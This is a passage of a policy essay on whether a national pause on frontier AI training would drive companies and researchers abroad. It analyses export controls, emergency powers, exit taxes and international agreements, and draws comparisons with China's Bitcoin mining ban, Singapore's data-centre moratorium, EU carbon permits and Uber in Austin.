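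Such research could weaken the threshold of 10^25 operations in the Sanders–Casar bill. If methods became ten times as efficient, a legal run of just under 10^25 operations would produce a model that previously needed almost 10^26. At the rates of progress that Barnett cites, a tenfold gain would take between about seven months and just over two years. Those rates describe the whole field working freely. A small group abroad would be slower, but if it published its results, everyone could use them.

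Barnett's concern is strongest for a long pause, which would give the group time to find such methods. It is weaker where the refusing country has few chips, because researchers need to run experiments to learn which ideas work. Fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a modest number of departures could matter a great deal. Barnett points out that their small number would make it hard for a government to recruit many of them for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

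Restrictions on movement may not stop these people. A researcher at the Singapore institute RSIS told the broadcaster CNA that elite researchers and founders may still have the means to cross borders while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile, according to extracts in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). A new laboratory needs both groups, so it might attract famous leaders and still struggle to find enough experienced engineers.

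If AI models can design and run most experiments, a laboratory abroad would need fewer people, and a researcher who moves there without a capable model or chips would add less. But a few people with both could do the work of a large team. Barnett therefore expects restrictions on human researchers to become far less effective once AI can do the research.

If the pause starts before research is automated, and stops the models that would automate it, human experts stay scarce and foreign employers have good reason to keep bidding for them. If the pause starts afterwards, a government should worry more about copies of the models than about resignations.

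### Which pause would send people abroad

One person can move much faster than a company. Suppose that moving takes a researcher three months and costs $200,000 in lost pay and other expenses, and that working abroad during the pause is worth an extra $20,000 a month. The move pays off if the pause lasts more than 13 months, compared with three years and nine months for the company in the earlier example. These amounts are invented, and many people would stay for family reasons whatever the pay, but researchers could plausibly start leaving years before it made sense for their employer to go.

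| Form of national pause | What a frontier researcher could still do at home | Reason to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days after each new model | Almost everything, using older models | Weak |
| One-year halt on large training runs | Smaller experiments, safety research and work on existing products | Weak for most |
| The same halt with no end date | The same work, with no prospect of building a successor | Strong for people who train the largest models |
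| Halt with no end date, plus limits on research | Little work on general AI capabilities | Strongest |

The last form is closest to what Barnett thinks a lasting restraint would require. Unless other countries joined it, a government would therefore face the most departures under the kind of pause that departures would weaken most. AI researchers could also leave in anticipation of research limits, while a legislature was still debating them. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem-cell scientist, decided to leave California for Britain before Bush announced the 2001 policy, and gave political uncertainty as a main reason.

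Researchers and new projects that leave without the company weaken a pause more than they press a government to relax it. A chief executive can offer to stay in return for a concession, but researchers deciding separately can't make that offer together. Their jobs are also a tiny part of national employment, so voters would hardly notice the losses.

Such departures can still become an argument for loosening the rules. Glennon told the Senate Budget Committee that outdated immigration laws were sending jobs, start-ups and investment to other countries. AI companies could cite the number of researchers who have left the country in the same way, without threatening to leave themselves. Officials do worry about talent. In August 2026 the White House promised to attract and retain top foreign scientists in fields critical to national security. Graham (2026) points out in *White House S&T strategy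 calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* that the White House's security strategy of the previous year had said that global talent "undercuts American workers". The change shows that concern about talent can affect policy, but not that departures caused the change.

A government that relaxed a pause late would gain little, because many of the researchers who had moved abroad would stay there even after the pause ended. After two years they would have new jobs, and their children would have new schools. Companies that wanted the rules relaxed would therefore do better to publicise the first few resignations than to wait for an exodus.

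## How governments can block or discourage departure

A government that faces an exit threat can try to judge whether the company will leave, and it can also change what the company would gain by leaving. *Structuring Power* (Farrell and Newman, 2015) argues that exit options come out of political struggles, whereas studies of business power often treat the ability to move as a by-product of globalisation. The paper calls the ability to shape exit options structuring power. A company's structural power depends partly on structuring power, because a threat to leave gives the company little leverage if it has nowhere to go.

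A state can use structuring power in two ways. It can extend its own jurisdiction so that its rules still bind a company that has moved, or get other jurisdictions to change their rules so that the company meets the same restriction wherever it goes. Farrell and Newman's case studies concern privacy and accounting rules, but a government that paused AI could use both methods. The United States uses the first when it controls what foreign data centres do with American chips. It would be using the second if it persuaded the United Arab Emirates to adopt the pause.

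### Redwood Research's argument

Redwood Research argues that the American president could stop a frontier company from leaving, and probably would. Export law already covers AI chips, and carrying chips out of the country counts as an export even if nobody sells them. The president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the government freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest. To use it, the president has to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, and Redwood expects officials to see frontier AI outside American control as one. Almost any move would involve a foreign landlord, bank or supplier, so the government would have transactions it could block. Neither power requires a new vote in Congress, and people who break either law can go to prison.

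A frontier AI company couldn't leave secretly. Hundreds or thousands of employees would have to know about the move, and the company would need to move millions of chips, while smugglers often carry a few thousand at a time. Any bank, shipping firm or cloud provider that helped would be breaking the law too.

If the company instead abandoned its American assets and started again abroad, it would lose its American investors and banks and struggle even to pay its staff. Washington could also tell chipmakers that they would lose American equipment and software if they supplied the company.

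Redwood Research's essay also argues that the US government would have the political will to stop a frontier company from leaving. It compares such a departure to Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada. Officials would fear that other companies might follow, and both parties already treat the American lead in AI as a matter of national security. The US government has also been willing to pressure its allies, for example by using sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran. The essay concludes that companies can't gain leverage by threatening to relocate, and adds that blocking a departure would be much easier than nationalising a company, which would require Congress to act.

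### What the law allows

The claim about chips is the strongest. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, can change its rules without advance notice or public comment, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). It can also send a single company a private letter requiring a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

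But the rules in force would not stop every move. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules that took effect on 19 November 2026, lists the destinations to which exports of advanced chips need a licence. The list includes China and the Gulf states, and the new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Britain, Canada and most of the European Union are not on it, so an American company could generally ship its chips to London unless the government intervened. The government could do so within a day if it noticed and wanted to.

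The new rule also gives companies a reason to keep their headquarters in the United States. In the five added countries, qualifying buyers with an American headquarters or parent company don't need a licence. An AI company with a data centre in Malaysia would lose that exemption if it moved its headquarters to Singapore. The rule also keeps American control over certain chips made abroad with American technology, so a company that left its old chips behind could have trouble replacing them.

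Moving a company's intellectual property abroad would not necessarily be illegal, although the essay says it would be. The Biden administration put some model weights on the export control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration didn't enforce the control and formally removed it in November 2026. The government could still restrict one company's weights by letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. However, a company can send its weights abroad in minutes, so a letter that arrived after it had decided to leave might be too late.

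### The June 2026 controls

Commerce used these powers on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. The government worried that users could bypass the safeguards against cyberattacks, though Anthropic thought the problem was minor. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone. Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again two weeks later and ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls* (2026).

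This is strong evidence that Washington can disrupt a frontier company's business overnight, but much weaker evidence that the courts would uphold such an order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had long said that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that Commerce lacked the power. The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it covered foreigners from every country. A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

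These doubts would matter less if a company tried to move its weights abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is a considerable stretch to treat a chatbot's reply as an export of the model, but that giving someone access to the weights probably counts as releasing technology. The government would therefore have a better case for stopping a company from taking its weights abroad than it had for stopping foreigners from using Fable.

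A government that used controls on model weights to keep a company from leaving might also drive away some of the company's staff. Rozenshtein warns that such controls would prevent employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents from working with the models, and would make it harder for American companies to hire foreign researchers.

### Emergency powers after the tariff ruling

In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not let the president impose tariffs. As Redwood Research notes, the ruling leaves in place the president's powers to block and prohibit transactions, which the law lists explicitly, unlike tariffs.

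The ruling could still help a company challenge an order to stay in the United States. According to the lead opinion, the president needs clear authorisation from Congress for such an extraordinary claim of power. A company could argue that stopping an American firm from moving to Canada is an extraordinary use of a law about foreign threats. The government's case would probably be stronger if it blocked a specific payment to a foreign data centre than if it froze all the company's assets.

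IEEPA also contains an exception for "informational materials", which Congress added to protect the free flow of information. According to Harvard Law Review, the exception arguably covers Fable and its outputs, and a company might make the same argument about its model weights. IEEPA is therefore better suited to blocking transfers of money than of models.

Banks would drop a relocated company if the Treasury imposed sanctions on it, but the move alone would not oblige them to. Imposing sanctions would mean treating a company founded in San Francisco somewhat like a Russian arms dealer. The US government might do that to a company that had fled with its weights in defiance of an order, but the decision would be much harder if the company had moved openly to Britain and the British government had welcomed it.

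### Objections to the argument

The American government has allowed chip sales to China and huge data centres in the Gulf, which some critics take as evidence that it would let a company leave too. The essay's reply, that exporting chips is different from losing a company, is convincing for a sudden departure but less so for a gradual one. A company might move a tenth of its training to the Gulf each year, with a licence each time, and no single step would look like leaving. Redwood Research expects that even a gradual move would cause a backlash, but the government has so far helped to build the data centres that would make such a move possible.

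A company could also move abroad and rent American chips instead of exporting its own. The US Commerce Department decided in 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule narrows this position only for customers based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. A company that moved to London could therefore still rent a data centre in Virginia, though the pause would apply in Virginia.

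Renting American chips in a third country would be more useful, and the November rule suggests how the government could prevent it. Exporters now need a licence if they know that chips will go to a data centre that provides those customers with more computing power than about 750 leading AI chips from 2023. At full speed, that many chips would take about five months to perform the 10^25 operations in the Sanders–Casar bill. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already serve them must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies.

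BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export limits. A similar rule against forbidden training runs would extend an American pause to American chips around the world. It would be harder to enforce than the current rule, because officials would have to know what customers were computing as well as who they were.

Staff can still leave the country when their company can't. Redwood Research accepts this, but doubts that they would remember enough to compete with American companies. That conclusion is less certain during a long pause, because the pause would also hold back the American companies.

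Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more broadly that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading. A government might still keep one American company at home, since it would know where the company's offices, chips and executives were. But if developers in other countries caught up, companies could use the leakage argument against the pause even though none had left.

The most serious objection is that all the powers in the essay belong to the president, who may not support the pause. If Congress passed a pause over a veto, the president could let companies move. To guard against this, Congress could use the same law to ban moving chips and weights abroad.

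Even a president who blocked the move might not defend the pause. Officials who want the United States to win the AI race would want to keep the company, but many would also dislike the pause that made it want to leave. They could stop it from leaving and then cite its wish to leave as a reason to repeal the pause. The political will that Redwood Research describes is therefore good evidence that a company would fail to leave, but not that the pause would survive.

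Using these powers also has drawbacks. Gioino (2026) reports in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* that five Democratic senators demanded to know the legal authority for the June controls and warned that foreign customers would respond to sudden shutdowns by switching to Chinese models. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) calls emergency export controls a blunt tool and wants more proportionate remedies.

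But the government's unpredictability may also discourage companies from threatening to leave. According to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026), AI companies feared in June that lobbying too hard could bring export controls or other retaliation. A threat to leave would presumably be riskier than lobbying.

### A limit on computing power abroad

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, is the closest the United States has come to a standing limit on how much of its AI industry could move abroad. It set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Trusted companies could build data centres in most countries without seeking permission each time, but they had to keep most of their chips in approved places.

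An American company with this status had to keep at least 50% of its advanced AI chips in the United States and at least 75% in a group of approved countries, according to Mayer Brown (2025). It also had to keep less than 7% of its computing power in any one country outside the group, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. A company with a million equally powerful chips would have faced these limits:

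| Location | Limit on chips |
|---|---|
| United States | At least 500,000 |
| All approved countries, including the United States | At least 750,000 |
| All other countries together | At most 250,000 |
| Any one of those other countries | Fewer than 70,000 |

Redwood Research describes the rule as requiring companies to keep half their computing power at home. Strictly, this was a condition of trusted status, and a company could still have applied for separate licences. But any company that wanted to build extensively abroad would have had a strong reason to accept the condition.

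The rule would have made it hard to leave completely, but it would not have enforced a pause. The company in the table could have put 500,000 chips in Britain, which is more than enough for a forbidden training run and about five times as many as OpenAI's site in Abilene had at the end of 2025. The limits were also percentages, so a company could have kept more chips abroad as it grew. A government that wanted to protect a pause would do better to limit what companies may do with American chips abroad, or to cap the number of chips at each foreign site.

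The 50% requirement also applied only to companies headquartered in the United States. A company that moved its headquarters to an approved country could have applied for the same status without meeting the requirement, though officials could have refused. The November 2026 exemption for American companies instead gives them a reason to keep their headquarters in the United States.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* describes the rule as a way to keep computing power under American oversight wherever it was located, but raises concerns about the burden on allies. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, uses the reversal to illustrate how much a state's power over AI depends on who is in office. The reversal also suggests that barriers to leaving can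 come under the same pressure as a pause. Companies that wanted to make their exit threats more credible could start by lobbying against those barriers.

### Market access, investment rules and exit taxes

A government can let a company leave but refuse to let it sell at home what it makes abroad. During a pause, the government could ban the sale of any new model whose training broke the pause's limits, wherever the training took place. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act already applies to companies based outside the EU if they put AI systems on the EU market.

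In the earlier example, leaving was worth $75 billion and staying $60 billion, so the company would stay if closing its home market to new models cost it more than $15 billion. The United States could easily impose a loss of that size on most American AI companies, but a country with 3% of their customers probably could not. A government would also have to keep the market closed while people in other countries used better models, and its own voters and businesses might demand access to them.

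Controls on outbound investment could stop domestic investors from funding a company that leaves. The United States already uses IEEPA to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. These rules are aimed at China and other adversaries, so an American fund could still finance a new laboratory in Toronto. The government could extend the rules to any laboratory that trained models above the pause's limit. Allies would probably find this easier to accept than a ban on investing in their countries, but it wouldn't stop Gulf sovereign wealth funds from providing the money instead.

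Exit taxes charge a company for moving its headquarters or assets abroad. American law already taxes some gains on assets that a company transfers to a foreign affiliate. It also generally keeps treating a company as American for tax purposes if its old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent. Moving the legal headquarters therefore often saves little tax.

A new exit tax on the company in the example would have to raise at least $15 billion to remove its reason to leave. If the government taxed the company's full home value of $60 billion at the federal corporate rate of 21%, it would collect $12.6 billion. Leaving would still be worth slightly more than staying, but even a small risk of the government blocking the move would then keep the company at home. Companies could leave before the tax took effect, so a legislature would need to apply it from the day it was announced.

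### China and Manus

China has used stronger measures against Manus, an AI company that had already left. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. Its founders built the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion.

In January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the deal complied with its laws on export controls, technology transfers and overseas investment. The *Financial Times* reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

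Manus remained within China's reach after moving to Singapore, mainly because China could still stop the founders at its border. American courts give citizens more protection against such travel bans, so an American administration could not easily copy this part of China's response. The review of the sale would be easier to copy, since the United States also controls technology transfers and some foreign investment.

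China did not stop the company from moving, and intervened only when an American company tried to buy it. Undoing a sale is harder than preventing a move, because employees may already have shared what they know with the buyer. Other Chinese founders might respond to the intervention by giving up plans to sell to foreigners, or by starting their companies in Singapore before officials in Beijing know about them.

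### States and smaller countries

Most governments have far fewer tools to keep companies from leaving than the US federal government or China's. A US state can't stop a company from moving to another state, and the Constitution leaves foreign trade mainly to the federal government. If California alone paused AI development, a company could move its servers to Nevada. EU members have a similar problem, because EU law protects a company's right to set up in another member state and to move money there.

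| Tool | US federal government | EU member state | US state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop chips or weights from leaving | Yes | To some extent for exports outside the EU, rarely within it | No |
| Block payments and investment abroad | Yes, under emergency powers | Very limited | No |
| Set conditions for selling at home | Yes | Yes, within EU law | Yes, within limits |
| Tax companies that leave | Yes | Yes, but often in instalments | Legally doubtful |
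| Join an international agreement | Yes | Yes | No |

Market access is a U.S. state's best tool. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even from farms in other states. California could try a similar rule for AI models. But Congress can override state laws on commerce, and AI companies that disliked the rule would have a strong reason to ask it to.

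A small country can have a lot of structuring power if it controls something AI companies can't do without. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and the Dutch government licenses exports of some of its equipment. The government could do little to stop a Dutch AI company from moving to Germany, but it could make frontier AI much harder to build anywhere by restricting those machines.

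### An agreement that removes destinations

An international pause would discourage companies from leaving, because they would gain little by moving to a country with the same rules. Barnett thinks such an agreement could start with the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. Members would put large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and check that the others were doing the same. These checks would also make it easier to detect a company that had secretly moved its training.

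The agreement would have to cover nearly every country that could host a frontier company, because the company needs only one. Suppose three countries could host it, and each independently has a 50% chance of joining. The chance that at least one stays out is 87.5%, so the company could wait to see which one does and move there. All three would be more likely to join if they made their decisions together, as they might if they all depended on the United States for chips and security.

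The last country outside the pause would have the most to gain from staying out. If Britain, Canada and the Gulf states joined, an outsider with enough electricity could hope to attract every company that wanted to keep training larger models. To persuade it to join, the members would have to offer benefits or threaten penalties large enough to outweigh that gain.

Governments could use control of the chip supply to discourage companies from leaving. Barnett recommends keeping the chip supply chain as concentrated as it is now. If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all refused to supply a country outside the agreement, that country could welcome an AI company but would struggle to provide the computing power the company needed. This would work less well if Chinese chipmakers caught up and China stayed out of the agreement.

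The hardest part of an international agreement to pause would be getting rivals to trust each other. The United States and China might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, even if both wanted a pause. Barnett cites the START treaties as evidence that such inspections are possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But a war between the United States and China would make an agreement impossible, and having more independent powers in the world would make it harder to include everyone. A government that planned to rely on an agreement would therefore need its own export controls while it negotiated, and might need them again if the agreement broke down.

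## What happened when other restricted industries could leave

No binding AI pause has yet given companies a reason to relocate, so evidence about how governments respond has to come from other industries. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, the European Union put a price on industrial carbon emissions, and the city of Austin required Uber and Lyft drivers to submit fingerprints. In each case, companies could move at least some of their business elsewhere. The largest concessions did not come from the governments that lost the most business.

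### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that compete to solve puzzles for new bitcoins. The machines work wherever there is cheap electricity and an internet connection. China's share of the world's mining power fell from 75.5% in September 2019 (Rauchs, *Geographic shift*, 2021) to 46% in April 2021 (TRT World, *US eclipses China as global hub for Bitcoin mining*, 2021). Both figures come from Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance data.

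The Chinese government announced a crackdown that May, and provinces began closing mines in June. A national notice followed in September. According to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021), the notice barred power companies from supplying miners and made blocking new mines one of the criteria for judging how well officials were saving energy. It described mining as an industry that used a lot of energy, emitted a lot of carbon and contributed little to the economy. It also required officials to distinguish mining from cloud computing and big data, which China wanted to keep.

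The table shows each country's share of the world's mining power. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the Cambridge Centre. The 2026 figures come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), which uses industry data, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
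| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | About 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The American share doubled in four months, mostly because China's exit shrank the world total. If China's 46% had shut down and no machines had moved, the American share would still have risen from 16.8% to 31% (16.8 ÷ 0.54). Absolute mining power is a better measure of relocation. In the United States it grew by 63% between June and August 2021, and by another 66% by January 2022. Some of this growth came from new equipment, since American mining power had also grown by 66% in the first half of 2021.

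Many machines did leave China. A *Financial Times* investigation, summarised by fDi Intelligence, found that 14 of the largest mining companies moved more than two million machines to the United States, Canada, Kazakhstan and Russia. Mott reports in *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia* that another 700,000 sat in storage because they were faulty or not worth shipping. A Russian hosting company said the shortage had shifted from equipment to places to put it. Even so, the world's total mining power had almost returned to its pre-ban level by late December 2021, six months after its low point.

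Bitcoin's payout rules gave miners an unusually strong reason to move. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that the network pays out roughly the same number of new bitcoins however many machines are running. When some miners stop, the others therefore earn more. If 46% of mining power disappeared and the price of bitcoin held steady, each remaining machine would earn about 1.85 times as much (1 ÷ 0.54). An AI developer abroad would not gain automatically in this way if an American one paused. It might win customers or investors, but only by building a better model.

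Miners had also started leaving before the ban. Rauchs told fDi Intelligence that political and regulatory risk had made China less attractive than other countries for about a year and a half before the ban. Bit Digital, an American mining company, began moving its machines out of China in March 2020. This fits Przeworski and Wallerstein's finding that owners respond to a policy they expect, though part of the fall in China's share before the ban may only reflect faster growth elsewhere.

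Kazakhstan shows how quickly a host country can change its mind. Trucks full of mining machines crossed the border from China, and owners looking for space flooded Kazakh mining companies with calls, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). By the end of 2021 the country was having repeated power cuts. The government raised taxes on miners and began to close unregistered mines. An AI company that moved to a country with a weak grid could face the same trouble, and would have far more money tied up in its buildings than the miners had.

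### Mining that never stopped

The zero in the table for August 2021 is almost certainly wrong. China's reported share rose from zero that month to 22.3% in September, and according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), miners are unlikely to have found or built that much hidden capacity in a month. The Centre gets its data from mining pools, groups of miners who combine computing power and share rewards, and the pools can see only where a member's internet connection appears to be. Many Chinese miners probably kept running through the summer and disguised their location. In August, Germany and Ireland together appeared to have 9% of the world's mining power, but Rauchs found little or no evidence that mining was growing in either country.

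Covert mining has continued in China since the ban. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* put China's share of global mining at 14% in October 2025 and quoted another estimate of 15–20%. Philpot's figure for mid-2026 is lower, partly because officials in Xinjiang have been closing underground mines. It still amounts to about 115 exahashes a second (an exahash is a billion billion guesses at the puzzle), compared with roughly 75 for all of China's legal mining in January 2021. Newer machines make many more guesses with the same electricity, so the increase does not mean that mining in China uses more power than it did before the ban.

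Two gaps in the ban helped miners. China still allowed companies to make and sell mining machines, and the manufacturer Canaan earned 30.3% of its revenue there in 2024, up from 2.8% in 2022. A source at a machine maker also told Reuters that local governments short of cash had built too many data centres, which left excess electricity and computing power for miners to use. If that is right, some local governments had begun to depend on an industry that the national government had banned.

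Beijing kept the ban. In February 2026 eight agencies renewed it and said that existing mines would have to close, according to Reed Smith's *China's new regulatory framework on RWA tokenisation*. But the ban did less for the climate than for China's electricity supply. The Cambridge Centre cites research by de Vries and colleagues suggesting that the ban increased Bitcoin's worldwide environmental footprint because the mining moved abroad.

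Bitcoin mining, like frontier AI, needs large numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of power. But a mining machine can work on its own, so underground miners spread theirs across many small sites, often with off-grid electricity. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so it would be harder to hide and much slower to move. The more useful warning for a pause is that a government that halted training but still let anyone buy chips and build data centres would leave in place most of what a company needed to break the rule.

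### Singapore's halt on new data centres

Singapore told the industry in 2019 that it was pausing the growth of data centres, but existing sites kept running. ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres* reports that data centres used about 7% of the country's electricity in 2020, and that Singapore had around 70 of them by the end of 2021, with a combined capacity of just over a gigawatt.

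Unlike China, Singapore wanted the industry it was restricting. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres*, the minister, Chan Chun Sing, described data centres as an important part of the digital economy and named Facebook and Alibaba among the companies that ran regional businesses from them. The problem was how much water and electricity the centres used.

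Companies that wanted new capacity looked across the border to Johor, Malaysia. Morgan Lewis' *Singapore announces data center capacity allocation call* (2026) attributes this to scarce land, strict planning controls and environmental rules. Building in Singapore also cost $14.53 per watt in 2025, second only to Tokyo. Some projects would therefore have gone to Johor without any halt, so not all of Johor's growth was leakage. However, Data Centre Magazine (2022) wrote that the moratorium had weakened Singapore's position as the leading market in Southeast Asia.

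The government reopened the market in July 2022 with a competition for a small amount of new capacity. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) sets out the terms. A new data centre could use at most 1.3 units of electricity in total for every unit that reached its computing equipment, and it had to earn the top grade in Singapore's green certification scheme. Applicants also had to present plans to cut emissions, state how much they would invest, and propose other business they would bring, such as research and development.

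| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Winners announced | July 2023 | August 2026 |
| New capacity | About 80 megawatts | 200 megawatts |
| Bids | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Winners | 4 | 4 |
| Electricity allowed per unit of computing | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Minimum share of power from approved green sources | None specified | 50% |

The government did make a small concession. It had planned to approve no more than three projects, according to Global Compliance News' *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres* (2022), but it approved four. Microsoft was among the winners, as Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme* reports. The second round had stricter terms, as Withers' *Singapore's second data centre call for application* notes, but it again drew more than 20 bids, according to Pinsent Masons. The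 companies that could build in Johor evidently still wanted to be in Singapore as well.

It is hard to say how much the loss of business to Malaysia influenced the reopening. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *EDB and IMDA launch pilot data centre call for application* called the halt a "temporary pause" and listed strengthening the country's position as a regional hub among the new scheme's aims, so officials cared about falling behind other countries. But a government desperate to win companies back would hardly have offered them only 80 megawatts, about 8% of existing capacity, four years after it stopped approving new sites. Competition from abroad probably affected when Singapore reopened more than what it required of companies.

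The halt in the Sanders–Casar bill would likewise last until officials had written new rules. Singapore's review took about three years, and data centres were much better understood than frontier AI is. The comparison is weaker on leakage, because a data centre in Johor uses Malaysian land, water and power, so Singapore got most of what it wanted even when companies left. A government that paused AI because it feared dangerous models would gain much less if companies built them in a neighbouring country.

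### Free permits in the EU carbon market

The European Union's emissions trading system requires power plants and factories to hand in a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Firms can buy and sell permits, so each tonne has a price. A European chemical company that pays this price may have to compete with foreign companies that don't, and might prefer to produce abroad. To prevent this, the EU gave free permits to carbon-intensive and trade-exposed industries. A firm with free permits can still profit from cutting emissions by selling the permits it doesn't use, but it loses this subsidy if it closes its European plant.

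Martin, Muûls and colleagues (2014), in *Industry compensation under relocation risk*, examined whether free permits went to the firms that might otherwise leave. They asked managers whether carbon pricing would lead them to move production abroad or close, and scored the answers from 1 (no effect) to 5 (complete relocation or closure). They also asked how free permits would change the answer. This second question matters more, because a subsidy is poorly spent on firms that would leave even with it or stay without it.

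Let p(x) be the probability that a firm leaves if it receives permits worth x, and let d be the damage from its leaving, such as the number of jobs lost. One more euro of permits reduces the expected damage by d times the fall in p. A fixed budget of permits reduces total expected damage the most when this reduction is the same for every firm that receives permits. Otherwise the government could reduce the damage further by moving a euro of permits from a firm where it has less effect to one where it has more.

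Suppose a paper mill and a chemical plant each employ 1,000 people and each get free permits worth €10 million. Another €1 million in permits would lower the chemical plant's chance of leaving by two percentage points, which would save 20 jobs on average. Taking €1 million in permits from the paper mill would raise its chance of leaving by only 0.1 percentage points, which would lose one job on average. Moving the permits would therefore save a net 19 jobs on average, at no cost to the government.

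In the published paper, Martin and colleagues find that the EU was substantially overcompensating firms for the risk that they would leave, and that better targeting would have cut the total risk of job losses by more than half for the same money. In an earlier working paper, they estimated the overcompensation at about €6.7 billion a year and the possible cut in risk at two-thirds. The amounts depend on the method, but in both versions they find that much of the money went to firms that would not have left.

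Managers may have exaggerated their risk of leaving, since they knew that doing so could help them keep receiving permits. If they did, the true overpayment was even larger. The same incentive would make the better allocation difficult to run, because if officials allocated permits according to what managers told interviewers, every manager would have a reason to report a high risk of leaving.

Later research has found little sign that firms moved. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, found no evidence of leakage in trade flows. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022), in *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies*, found no evidence that multinationals had shifted emissions out of Europe. Many firms had free permits in the years studied, and the carbon price was often low, so these results don't show what would have happened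 if every firm had paid a high price. But they do make it harder to argue that European industry was about to leave.

A government that wanted to compensate AI companies during a pause could study each one instead of paying the whole industry, because there would be only a few. Like Martin and colleagues, it could ask how much a given payment would change a company's decision about whether to leave, and it could check the answer against the company's contracts for chips and power. However, firms can pay a carbon price and keep operating, whereas a pause forbids the work. A subsidy worth a few per cent of revenue might keep a chemical plant in Europe but do nothing to keep a company that thought it was about to lose its lead in AI.

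### Uber and Lyft in Austin

In December 2015, Austin's city council passed an ordinance requiring fingerprint-based background checks for drivers at companies such as Uber and Lyft. The companies were expected to get 99% of their drivers to comply (Community Impact, 2017). They forced a public vote on looser rules, Proposition 1, and spent almost $9 million on the campaign (*Uber and Lyft resume operations in Austin*, The Daily Texan, 2017). On 7 May 2016, 56% of voters rejected the proposition. Both companies then suspended their services in the city (Planetizen).

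Leaving cost the ride-hailing companies very little compared with closing a factory, because drivers owned the cars and the companies could switch the app off and back on later. They gave up about a year of fares in one city. They also showed other cities that they would leave, which may have been worth more to them than the fares.

Uber could have kept operating under Austin's fingerprint rule. Houston also required fingerprints, and Uber agreed to stay there at least until the city had hosted the Super Bowl in February 2017, according to The Texas Tribune (2017). Uber may have found Houston's larger market worth the trouble, or it may have picked Austin as the place to make a point after losing a vote there. Either way, it left Austin for bargaining reasons as well as because of costs.

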